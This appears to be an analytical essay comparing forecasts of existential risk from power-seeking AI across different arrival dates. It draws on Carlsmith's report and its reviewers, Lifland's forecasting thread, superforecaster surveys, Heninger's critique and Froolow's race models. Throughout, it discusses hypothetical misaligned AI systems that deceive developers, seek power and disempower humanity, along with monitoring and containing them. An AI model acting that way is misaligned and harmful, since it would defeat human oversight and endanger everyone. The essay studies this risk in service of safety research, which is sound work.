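Carlsmith's first reply was that practical alignment may not be very hard in absolute terms once people can build APS systems. Whether a system seeks power depends on its capabilities, its objectives and the circumstances it meets, and people can influence all three. They can limit its capabilities and monitor it, perhaps with the help of other AI. He still expected trouble controlling objectives, but repeated his report's hope that training against visible power-seeking would help a lot, provided that developers kept realistic control over the system after release. He left open how often developers could keep such control.

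Kokotajlo and Carlsmith disagree mostly about how difficult alignment is at any date. If alignment is easy, it is probably easy in 2030 as well as in 2060. But Carlsmith's condition, "once you can build APS systems at all", leaves open whether more time would make alignment easier. The arrival date matters little if people learn to align such systems largely by learning to build them, but it matters a lot if alignment needs a separate body of research. Carlsmith himself had counted fifty years of possible progress as a reason for hope.

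Carlsmith also replied that he was less convinced that misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy, whether because of deception or for other reasons. Kokotajlo had conceded that the tendency to deceive doesn't depend on the date, so this too is largely a dispute about AI systems and companies in general. The exception is pressure from regulators and the public, which Kokotajlo thought would take years to build up.

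Carlsmith's third reply was that arrival by 2035 does not imply a fast takeoff. He took Kokotajlo to be relying on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI keeps getting more capable as developers train larger models with more data and computing power. He argued that scaling might work well enough to produce some APS systems without quickly producing ones that are far better than humans at nearly every task, including tasks that take a long time or for which there is little data.

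Carlsmith is right that early arrival doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. But Kokotajlo's argument requires only that a fast takeoff be more likely after an early arrival than a late one, which Carlsmith didn't deny.

In the last reply, Carlsmith said he was more optimistic about the ability of something like present-day humanity to prevent failures on a scale that would disempower nearly everyone. He agreed that COVID and its politicisation were an instructive example. He also guessed that there would be warning shots both before and after 2035, even if APS systems became possible before then. The AI incidents of 2026 are some evidence for his guess about warning shots before 2035.

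Kokotajlo and Carlsmith both had the institutions of 2021 in mind here and disagreed about whether they were good enough. Someone who thinks today's institutions would cope has little reason to fear that an early arrival would overwhelm them. The only part of this reply that concerns the date is the number of warning shots before 2035.

### How much of the 50% could come from the date

Most of Kokotajlo's mechanisms apply to premises 4 and 5, and Carlsmith's probabilities limit how much the arrival date could change the estimated risk through those premises. The table leaves out premise 1 and shows the risk assuming APS systems arrive. The last column has the figures from Kokotajlo's review of the report.

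| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Premises 4 and 5 certain | Premise 3 raised as well | Kokotajlo's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 66% | 75% |
| 4. Deployment and great damage | 65% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Risk if APS systems arrive | 7.9% | 30% | 50% | 57% |

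If an early date made premises 4 and 5 certain, so that no failure was prevented or contained, the risk would rise from 7.9% to 30%. Somebody who shares Carlsmith's view of alignment could therefore still think that the date matters a great deal. But for the risk to reach 50%, premise 3 would also have to rise from 40% to 66%, and probably further, since premises 4 and 5 would not really be certain.

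Kokotajlo therefore needed the alignment-difficulty premise to be much more likely than Carlsmith thought. Having less time for research and for studying the systems could make it more likely, but he had conceded that the tendency to deceive doesn't depend on the date, and his review gave the premise a single estimate of 75% for arrival at any time up to 2070. This doesn't prove that he thought alignment equally hard at every date, because the estimate averages over early and late arrivals. His median arrival year was 2030 and he gave arrival by 2070 a 77% chance, so arrival by 2030 accounted for about two thirds of the cases in that average.

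The largest proportional gap between Kokotajlo and Carlsmith is on premise 5, which Kokotajlo puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 40%. Takeoff speed affects this premise more than any other, so their disagreement over whether an early arrival means a fast takeoff probably explains much of the gap. The rest comes from their different views of how well people would respond to a disaster.

On the EA Forum, where he also posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith doubted that many people who rejected his overall risk estimate would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to the method. Kokotajlo disputed both the probabilities and the method. His own six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% because he thought that multiplying stages gives too low an answer.

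### Two arguments that don't depend on the date

Kokotajlo had another objection to the 5% that doesn't depend on the arrival date. Multiplying Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40% for premises 3 to 5 gives about 10%. Kokotajlo read this as 90% confidence that people would solve the alignment problem and use the solution in time. He couldn't be that confident, given how badly the world handles simpler problems with known solutions.

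Carlsmith replied that 10% was not obviously overconfident, and suggested that they might mean different things by the problem being "real" and getting "solved". His figures support this. Of the remaining 90%, 60 points are the chance that alignment is not much harder than building an attractive but misaligned system. Another 14 are the chance that alignment is much harder but people avoid great damage, and about 16 are the chance that the damage happens but doesn't grow into the disempowerment of humanity. So two thirds of his confidence came from the chance that the problem is manageable from the start, which isn't quite the same as expecting people to solve a hard one.

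Kokotajlo then compared AI with nuclear winter, the cooling of the climate that could follow a large nuclear war. Someone in the past could have argued that countries wouldn't build enough weapons, that warning shots would make them careful, and that leaders would back down after an accident. Kokotajlo thought that this reasoning would have put the probability of nuclear winter below 10%, and that the true probability had been higher. He also thought nuclear winter was easier to avoid, because it is easier to persuade people that bombs are dangerous than that a popular and profitable AI product is.

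Carlsmith answered that his case didn't rest on such a general argument, since it included the possibility that alignment isn't that hard. He added that a nuclear war might not put enough smoke into the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter, and that a nuclear winter would be unlikely to disempower humanity permanently, which his premise 5 requires. He also thought mutually assured destruction was a distinctly dangerous situation that doesn't apply to many uses of AI. But he had some sympathy for the broader lesson from nuclear weapons, climate change and laboratory accidents, which is that people sometimes keep using a technology after seeing evidence that it risks a global catastrophe.

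The comparison is more useful as a warning against assuming that people will stop in time than as a numerical estimate, because nobody knows the true probability of a nuclear winter in the twentieth century. The warning applies equally whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2060.

### Changing the odds of an early arrival

In a December 2021 discussion of timelines, Kokotajlo said that Carlsmith's 20% chance of APS systems by 2030 was not much different from his own 50% for making decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter, especially to someone who believes the risk is much higher if timelines are short.

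If the extra 30 points all come from later arrivals before 2070, the effect on the total risk is:

change in total risk = 0.30 × (risk after an early arrival − risk after a late arrival)

If the risk is 50% after an early arrival and 10% after a late one, the gap between the two forecasts adds 12 percentage points to the total, but it adds nothing if the risk is the same at both dates. Kokotajlo may still have been right about decisions, since a 20% chance of dangerous systems within nine years is enough to justify a lot of preparation. But if early arrival is much more dangerous, as he believes, the gap matters more for the risk estimate.

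The same question came up in 2022, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. One commenter described their own view as roughly what Christiano would think if he had much shorter timelines. Christiano asked whether shorter timelines should change any of his disagreements, and put the chance of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, at about 15% by 2030 and about 40% by 2040.

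The commenter thought most of the disagreements would remain. But if Christiano gave 50% to 2030 instead of 15%, they expected him to predict a faster takeoff, a greater chance of one developer or place pulling ahead, less competent governments, less effective policy, less progress on alignment, fewer useful warning shots and a significantly higher overall risk. The list is Kokotajlo's from the year before with a few additions. Christiano did not make this prediction himself.

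The commenter also described the late-arrival world they thought Christiano expected. In 2035 people are still in control, and there are huge numbers of cheap AI systems that are impressive but lack some key skills. Minor disasters have served as warning shots, policymakers know the arguments, and there are probably treaties. Alignment research has had thirteen more years, and the singularity is still at least five years away. The commenter thought things had a better than even chance of turning out well in that world, which leaves room for substantial danger even if advanced AI arrives late.

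Much of this late-arrival scenario depends on a gradual takeoff, which a late date doesn't guarantee. Christiano had written that transformative AI was more likely to take years than decades, with a real chance of months, and another commenter asked how this fit with a 40% chance by 2040. Christiano replied that he meant the time from AI having a large effect on the world, such as raising GDP by 10%, to AI transforming it, for example by making the economy double every year or two. He thought this stretch might take only months, though he expected it to begin later than Kokotajlo did.

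## Forecasts of catastrophe for different arrival dates

In September 2022 Eli Lifland, who now co-writes the AI Futures Project's updates, asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of five future periods. *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) gives his own estimates. Earlier surveys had asked when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was, but he knew of none that asked how the risk changed with the date.

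### Lifland's estimates

Lifland called his reasoning exploratory. He put the overall chance of a catastrophe at about 50% and split the other 50% among three ways things could go well:

- Alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense precautions are enough (10%).
- Alignment is hard, and researchers solve it without much help from governance, probably by using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones (20%).
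- Alignment is hard, and researchers solve it with a lot of help from governance, which slows development and gives them time to study systems that are useful for research but not yet able to cause a catastrophe (20%).

Lifland thought the arrival date would hardly matter if alignment is easy, though a short timeline might hurt a little. He expected a later date to help most if researchers have to solve a hard problem largely by themselves, because more people could join the field and do more work. But he wasn't sure how much it would help, since on some assumptions a later arrival leaves less time to study strong systems.

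In scenarios where avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on governance, he was unsure whether a later date would help. It would probably bring more warning shots, but the companies or countries leading by then might not care about alignment, which would make coordination harder. He guessed that the net effect was slightly positive.

The table gives the estimates he derived from this. The last column is an invented forecast for someone who has moved most of their probability to the next few years.

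| AGI arrives | Risk if it does (Lifland) | Chance of arrival (Lifland) | Chance of arrival (invented early forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 30% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 2% |
| Total risk | | 50.45% | 57.4% |

Lifland's total comes from multiplying each risk by its weight:

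0.01 × 65% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.28 × 55% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.38 × 45% = 50.45%

The early forecast gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2040, compared with his 37%, yet the total risk rises by only seven points. The total is an average of the risks for five arrival periods, so it must stay between the lowest, 45%, and the highest, 65%. Each earlier period adds five points, and the early forecast makes the average arrival about 1.4 periods earlier. Even if AGI were certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030, the total would be 60%.

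Lifland's estimate of the risk is high for every arrival date. He put it at 45% even if advanced AI arrived after 2060, so most of his pessimism does not depend on short timelines. Applying his figures today assumes that he would still give the same risk for 2025 to 2030 after four years of alignment research and AI incidents.

Later the same month, he reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 35–40%. His numbers in the thread are consistent with that estimate, since arrivals before 2060 contribute 33 percentage points to his total and arrivals in the 2060s would add a few more.

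### The readers' estimates

About forty readers gave a figure for each period. Their median risks fall much faster than Lifland's.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's risk | Readers' median | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 87% | 40 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 74.5% | 42 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 65% | 43 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 46% | 41 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 34% | 42 |

Kokotajlo accidentally voted twice, and another reader seems to have done the same, but removing the duplicates changes no median by more than three points.

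With Lifland's weights, the readers' medians give a total of 49%, almost the same as his. With the early forecast they give 69%, a rise of 19 points, compared with seven for Lifland. These totals combine different people's answers, so they needn't match anyone's view, but they show how much the rise depends on the slope. Two people who agree that the overall risk is about 50% can disagree by more than ten points after news shortens both their timelines.

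Of the 37 readers who answered for both 2025 to 2030 and after 2060, 35 gave the later period a lower risk. The other two gave it a higher risk, one going from 36% to 63% and the other from 18% to 45%.

They agreed much less about the level of risk. For arrival between 2025 and 2030, their estimates ran from 3% to 99%. That range is more than twice as large as the fall in the median from that period to the last one, so knowing when someone expects advanced AI would tell you fairly little about their estimate of the risk.

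The readers were volunteers on two forums where many people worry about AI, and the poll showed each answer beside a name, so others' answers may have influenced some of them. One reader asked which definition of AGI Lifland meant and got no reply. Someone who pictured a system merely good at office work would have reason to estimate a lower risk than someone who pictured one far beyond human ability.

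In October 2022 the thread's question was posted on Metaculus as *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (Metaculus, 2022). By November 2025 the estimated risk was 28% for arrival in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. The estimate falls by almost half across these periods, as it does among the thread's readers, but it starts much lower. Metaculus displayed 50% for each of the two periods before 2030, which may only be the slider's starting position. There is therefore no reliable figure for arrival before 2030, the period that matters most to anyone who accepts the forecasts of 2026.

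Estimates of the chance of an AI takeover within, say, ten years don't show how the risk depends on the arrival date, because they combine the chance that advanced AI arrives in that period with the risk if it does. An estimate of 35% could come from a 90% chance of arrival and a 39% risk, or from a 50% chance of arrival and a 70% risk. News of an earlier arrival date would barely change the first forecaster's estimate but might raise the second's a lot.

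### Late arrival and deliberate delay

Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe at 90% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, and at 50% for each of the last two periods. He was surprised that the later figures were so high, because he had often said that people would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano were right about timelines. He still thought so, and explained that supposing AGI arrives in 2042 is different from supposing that Cotra's forecasts were right.

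Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner than that. If it hadn't arrived by 2042, he thought, AI might be harder to build than he had expected, or something strange might have delayed it. His example was a frightening AI accident in 2025, followed by a ban that worked for fifteen years until North Korea built AGI anyway. After such a ban, AI would be cheaper to build and there would be a lot of unused computing power, so takeoff would be faster. He thought this was more dangerous than the ordinary late arrival Cotra had in mind, but said he was very unsure of his figures for later dates.

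Two people can estimate different risks of catastrophe for AI arriving in 2042 because they imagine different reasons for the delay. The estimates also don't show how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk. A reader who gives 75% for 2028 and 45% for 2050 may give the lower number because they expect a gradual takeoff if AI comes late, and a pause wouldn't necessarily make takeoff gradual.

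*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses total existential risk, the cumulative chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause, to assess which arrival date people should want. By this measure, a delay also adds years in which another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, could happen before advanced AI arrives to help prevent it. Lifland's thread covers only catastrophes that AI causes, so its figures could be lower for a late date even if total risk were not.

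### Carlsmith's reviewers

None of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the alignment-difficulty premise for several dates, but their forecasts can be compared with one another. Each reviewer gave one probability for the date premise, and nearly all gave one for the alignment-difficulty premise. If people infer one from the other, reviewers who gave the date premise a high probability should tend to give the alignment-difficulty premise a high probability too.

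*Reviews of "Is power seeking AI an existential risk"* collects estimates from twelve reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited. Soares's 95% estimate is for a similar premise that assumes only that APS systems are possible.

| Reviewer | APS systems possible by 2070 | Alignment much harder | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | no figure | below 0.001% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 80% | 2% |
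| Soares | 85% | 95% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 12% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 2% |

The two columns do rise together, with a correlation of about 0.6 among the eleven reviewers who gave both figures. Most of the scatter comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who thought APS systems were likely but put the chance that alignment would be difficult at one in a thousand. Without him the correlation is 0.9. Because one reviewer changes the result this much, it is weak evidence about anyone else.

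David Wallace's review suggests one reason for the pattern. He suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. If he's right, people are unlikely to build such systems soon, and whoever does build them will already know a lot about controlling them. That one belief would explain his low figures for both premises, without either having to follow from the other.

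Leopold Aschenbrenner's figures are harder to interpret because he gave the date premise 25%, far below Carlsmith's 65%, but gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4. He may have thought the date made no difference to them, or he may have kept Carlsmith's numbers where he had no strong view. All the reviewers were responding to a report that already contained Carlsmith's estimates, so some of their agreement may come from anchoring.

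In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) wrote that his main disagreements with Carlsmith were about correction and catastrophe. He expected any misaligned system to appear in a world already full of other advanced AI, which people could use to fight it and to help with alignment. He compared such a system to a hostile country that other countries keep in check. Carlsmith replied that humans could still lose out to a group of competing misaligned systems, just as chimpanzees have lost out to humans even though humans compete with one another.

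If Aschenbrenner had been certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070, his total probability of catastrophe would have been 2.1%, much lower than the 7.9% that follows from Carlsmith's figures. Evidence for a sudden takeoff, or for many systems deceiving people together over a long period, could have changed his mind. He accepted that humanity would be doomed if somebody could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's. An early date would matter to him mainly if it meant that other AI systems weren't yet available to help.

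### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises. It labelled ten of them AI experts. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) summarises the results. The table groups the superforecasters by their initial answers on the date premise, which they gave separately.

| APS systems possible by 2070 | Superforecasters | Their figures for alignment much harder |
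|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | 5 | 40%, 50%, 50%, 60%, no figure |
| 35% | 2 | 20%, 100% |
| 60–70% | 5 | 5%, 10%, 40%, 50%, 70% |
| 80–92% | 9 | 10%, 37.5%, 40%, 49%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 95%, 100% |

Here the correlation drops to about 0.1. The median estimate for alignment difficulty was 50% among the nine people most confident that APS systems would be possible, and also among the six people with figures in the top two rows.

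The superforecasters may have differed from Carlsmith's reviewers because of who was in each group. Open Philanthropy chose reviewers who knew the debate about AI risk or could criticise the report in depth, and many of them probably had a worked-out view of how AI would develop. Many of the superforecasters had less reason to form one. With eleven people in one group and twenty in the other, chance could also explain much of the difference.

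After the first round, the superforecasters discussed their answers, and some others joined them. By May 2023 the group's median was 80% for the date premise and 58% for alignment difficulty, both higher than Carlsmith's figures. Their estimate of the overall risk was still only 1%, because they gave much lower chances to the last three premises: 25% for great damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics and said the results had changed his view only somewhat.

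The same group gave a 6% chance of extinction or a drastically reduced future by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. Dividing their 1% risk by 2070 by their 80% chance that APS systems become possible by then gives a 1.25% risk if they do. The 6% figure is nearly five times as high, which may partly reflect the extra 130 years and partly the higher bar for AGI, since they gave AGI by 2070 only a 40% chance.

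Some respondents gave overall risk estimates much higher than the product of their estimates for the six premises. One AI expert put the overall risk at 5%, but that person's six figures multiply to 0.007%. Another put it at 15%, and the product is 0.4%. They may have counted catastrophes that the six premises leave out, but those are unlikely to explain the first expert's gap of several hundred times. Ben Garfinkel, one of the original reviewers, was surprised that his own answers implied only 0.4%. He would have guessed a couple of percent, and he acknowledged that the long chain of premises might have lowered the figure. Because these products differ so much from people's direct estimates, their figure for any single premise is an unreliable guide to what they believe about it.

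A separate survey, on how the community working on existential risk should divide its resources, found a correlation of −0.25 between the dates when respondents expected AGI and their estimates of existential risk. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the relationship was weak.

### A general factor of doom

People might also give matching answers because they are generally pessimistic. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) discusses a survey of climate experts. Those who expected the worst damage and had the least confidence in current efforts were also more opposed to deliberately cooling the planet (geoengineering). Heninger expected the opposite, since people who think the present plan is failing should be more willing to consider another. He guessed that the experts had first decided how bad climate change was overall and then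 answered each question to match.

He suspected that something similar happens with AI. He listed nine questions, including when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values and how hard it is to enforce good rules for AI research. He thought some of the answers should be related, but that there are so many separate arguments that agreement across all nine would suggest a general factor. He recommended answering each question independently, using the answers to build several plausible futures, and only then estimating the overall risk.

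Heninger admitted that he had no good evidence, only a vague impression that many people's answers are correlated. He checked three pairs of answers in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, including the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of extinction from losing control of it. None of the pairs looked correlated, but he doubted that this settled much, because the survey wasn't of AI safety researchers. He also couldn't tell whether the respondents had detailed models of the future or no model at all.

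The climate example is weaker than it looks because, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Heninger's article, the survey measured opposition to geoengineering rather than doubt that it would work. A scientist may oppose geoengineering because it might work and so reduce the pressure to cut emissions.

Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and overall risk should be strongly correlated, and he was surprised that the correlation wasn't stronger. He argued, largely as he had to Carlsmith, that an early arrival tends to bring a fast takeoff and that both leave people less time to respond.

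Heninger had cited Christiano's opposite view that short timelines go with slow takeoff, because gradually improving AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo agreed that this speedup happens but thought it too weak to reverse the overall relationship.

Richard Korzekwa distinguished beliefs that should go together from beliefs that merely tend to. Someone who thinks current research will produce AGI by default and with little warning has reason to expect short timelines, fast takeoff, difficult alignment and poor coordination. But that doesn't explain why the same people often think that warning shots will have no good effect, that someone will build AGI even if others try hard to stop them, that less general AI hardly matters, or that computing power will keep getting cheaper on schedule. Kokotajlo largely agreed that these last four beliefs should be only mildly related to timelines, and that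 somebody should test how closely they are related in practice.

A person can therefore expect early arrival and difficult alignment without having inferred either from the other. For example, someone may think that large neural networks will soon become capable agents, and that nobody can see or choose those agents' goals, without ever having considered how much a later arrival would help. If their timelines got longer because neural networks had stopped improving, their view of alignment should probably change, but it needn't change if the reason was slower chip production.

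Asking the same person about several dates, as Lifland did, partly avoids this problem. Everyone who gave 90% or more for 2025 to 2030 and also answered for after 2060 put the later risk at 50% or lower, which general pessimism alone would not explain. Seeing the poll's five questions side by side may have encouraged people to vary their answers, so the date's true effect could be smaller, but it still influenced these readers' answers.

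## Froolow's models of alignment research racing capability

Lifland's readers estimated how the risk changes with the arrival date, but they weren't asked why. One possible reason is that alignment researchers are racing capability researchers and have longer to finish if advanced AI arrives late. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts on the EA Forum as Froolow, built a model of that race in 2023. It reuses the survey from Bates's earlier essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), which covered only people's uncertainty about each premise.

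### Picking the premises at random

For the earlier essay, Bates surveyed 42 people through LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that Bates removed the date premise by asking for the risk if somebody builds AGI, and added a step that excludes catastrophes people deliberately cause with AI they control. Multiplying the group's typical answer to each step gave a risk of 18.7%.

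Bates thought this single figure hid how much the respondents disagreed. The essay therefore uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplies the six answers together. Bates ran this 5,000 times.

The products are mostly small because a single low answer is enough to make them so, and no high answer can make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% does not change that. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Bates summarised all the runs as a risk of 1.6%.

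Each pick is independent of the others. Bates admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and critics concentrated on this. One commenter imagined a respondent who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the first person and 94% for the second, an average of 47%. If a computer picks each step's answer from either person at random, nearly every run mixes their answers, and the average falls to 2.6%.

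Bates later worked out how much this mattered in the survey:

| | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from random respondents multiplied | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Random picking gives a result almost half the plain average lower than the plain average itself. The difference is the covariance from the two-date example, but here the probabilities rise and fall together across people rather than dates. The comparison is approximate because some respondents skipped questions. Bates accepted that the method might be lowering the result by about 50%, but didn't consider this a fatal flaw when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

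Whether to add the missing points back depends on why the answers are correlated. If some respondents were simply gloomy, as Heninger suspected many people are, mixing their answers may remove a bias. But if they believed that a single cause, such as the early arrival of advanced AI, would make alignment hard and containment fail, mixing discards that belief.

The choice of average makes an even bigger difference. The geometric mean of odds multiplies n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives very low estimates much more influence than a plain average does. It has worked well for combining several forecasters' answers to one question. But Bates presented the runs as different worlds we might be living in, and the overall chance of a catastrophe is then the plain average across those worlds. Another commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the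 runs gave a risk above 35%. Those runs alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the plain average, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

The 1.6% figure also depends on a few very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the figure rose to about 7%. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, but Schukraft noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

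In the survey's one test of whether the date matters, Bates found no significant difference between the answers of respondents who expected AGI late and everyone else's. Seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 and three more named 2070 itself, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

### Adding dates

The idea of estimating when alignment will be solved came from a group at Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. *Safety timelines* (2022) describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard and then tried to draw timelines for solving alignment. Very few had thought about the question before, and those who answered arrived at 2037. The group turned this into a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. Comparing the curve with a Metaculus forecast for a weak form of AGI gave a 59% chance that alignment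 would be solved first.

They then took the average risk estimate of 24 researchers, about 29%, and reduced it according to the chance that a solution already exists:

risk if AGI arrives in year *t* = 29% × (1 − 0.9 × chance of a solution by year *t*)

The 0.9 is the group's guess at how likely a solution is to work. The formula gives a risk of about 25% if AGI arrives in 2027, 16% in 2037 and 7% in 2047. They offered the bell curve only as an illustration, and noted in a footnote that many of the 24 estimates already assume safety research exists, so the formula counts some of its benefit twice.

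Bates's second essay takes up the idea and argues that people who work on AI risk spend too much effort on the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain and too little on the chain's structure. Carlsmith asked whether a series of events will happen. Bates thought the better question was which of several outcomes will happen first, and set three of them against each other:

- A catastrophe that out-of-control AI doesn't cause. This covers a totalitarian takeover at any time from now, extinction from something like a pandemic at any time after the invention of AI, and people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe.
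- A catastrophe from out-of-control AI, which has to pass through Carlsmith's steps.
- A solution to alignment, which removes the risk from out-of-control AI completely.

In each run, the model gives every step a fixed probability of happening, equal to the survey average, and draws the dates at random from the respondents' answers, rather than using yearly transition rates. It then calculates when each of the three outcomes would arrive and takes the earliest as the result. Bates required AI to be invented before 2070 and ran the model thousands of times. When a respondent gave no date for alignment, Bates took this to mean that it can't be solved.

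Froolow's model without dates estimates a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, based on the survey answers. Adding dates lowers the estimate to 6.7%, about a third less. The total risk of disaster falls by less than this, because in some cases nuclear war, totalitarianism or another disaster happens first.

The rest comes from the spread in respondents' dates. Their median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. A model that used only the medians would have alignment arrive a few years after catastrophe in every run. But about a fifth of the respondents put alignment before catastrophe, so alignment comes first in some of the runs.

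Only one respondent expected researchers to solve alignment before anyone invents AI. The others who expected a solution in time thought it would come between invention and catastrophe. A premise about when AI will arrive, like Carlsmith's, doesn't specify how long that gap will be.

Bates also ran the model with AI invented in 2024 and in 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, though Bates wasn't confident that the model was good enough to support the yearly figure.

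One reason to treat the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% with caution is that the model draws the dates separately, just as the first essay drew the probabilities. A run can combine one person's early date for alignment with another person's late date for catastrophe, even if nobody believes in both. Someone who expects slow progress in AI probably expects slow progress in alignment too, and separate draws ignore that link. As a result, alignment probably comes first more often in the model than it would under the respondents' own views.

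The other problem is double counting, which Apart Research noticed in its own formula. Someone who says there is a 50% chance that alignment will be hard has probably already taken into account how much research will happen first. Carlsmith certainly had, since he mentioned fifty years of possible progress. Bates tried to avoid this by separating the case where alignment is trivially easy, which stays in Carlsmith's chain, from the case where it is hard but possible, which belongs to the race. The survey didn't ask people to make this distinction, and Bates said some of its questions were ambiguous.

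Bates listed other weaknesses. Money or expertise may limit alignment research more than time does, and governments might raise or cut its funding. The model is also a decision tree, used for a task that other kinds of model handle better. Bates feared that it might be "simple, compelling and wrong" because it gives definite dates, unlike Carlsmith's chain.

The models' most important weakness is their assumption that alignment is solved all at once and perfectly, so research has no effect on the risk until it removes it entirely. Bates suspected that this assumption was too strict and that people might settle for a solution that reduced the risk to about that of nuclear war.

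### A small model of the race

A much simpler model shows when the date matters. Suppose researchers have the same chance of solving alignment in every year, however long they have already been trying. Call the rate *r*. If APS systems arrive after *T* years, the chance that alignment is still unsolved is:

P(unsolved after *T* years) = exp(−*rT*)

With *r* = 0.05, alignment takes twenty years to solve on average, so the chance that it is still unsolved when advanced AI arrives depends heavily on the arrival date. That chance is 78% after 5 years and 9% after 49 years, the time between Carlsmith's report and 2070.

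But nobody knows the rate, *r*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy, with *r* = 0.5, and a 50% chance that it is very hard, with *r* = 0.005. The overall chance that alignment is unsolved is the average of the chances in the two cases.

| Yearly rate | Average time to a solution | Unsolved after 5 years | Unsolved after 49 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (easy) | 2 years | 8% | 0% | 8 points |
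| 0.05 (middling) | 20 years | 78% | 9% | 69 points |
| 0.005 (very hard) | 200 years | 98% | 78% | 19 points |
| 50% easy, 50% very hard | | 53% | 39% | 14 points |

The arrival date makes little difference if the problem is easy, because researchers will probably solve it even before an early arrival. It also makes fairly little difference if the problem is very hard, because they will probably fail even with 49 years. The date matters most when the difficulty is intermediate. The difference in the chance of success between arrival times *T*₁ and *T*₂ is largest when *r* = ln(*T*₂/*T*₁) / (*T*₂ − *T*₁). For 5 and 49 years this comes to 0.052, which is close to the middle rate in the table.

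Someone who is sure that alignment takes about twenty years should therefore care far more about timelines than someone who thinks it will take either two years or two hundred. The two can be equally worried about advanced AI arriving early, and both could call alignment hard.

Averaging the two rates before applying the formula gives the wrong probabilities. The average of 0.5 and 0.005 is 0.2525, which describes a fairly easy problem and matches neither case. It gives a 28% chance that alignment is unsolved after 5 years and almost no chance after 49, whereas the correct figures are 53% and 39%.

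If researchers have worked for five years without success, the chance that the problem is the very hard one rises from 50% to 92%, because they would probably have solved the easy one by then. The 44 extra years help so little because most of the cases still open after year 5 are ones that another few decades probably won't solve.

The model also limits how much a shorter timeline can raise the chance that alignment is unsolved when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster halves the expected time to arrival, for example from ten years to five. If *x* is the chance that alignment is unsolved at the earlier date, the chance at the later date is *x*², so the increase is *x* − *x*². This is at most 25 percentage points, which it reaches when researchers have an even chance of finishing by the earlier date. The limit also holds for any mixture of constant rates, so a forecaster who halves their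 timelines and raises the chance of failure by 40 points must be relying on something else, such as a faster takeoff.

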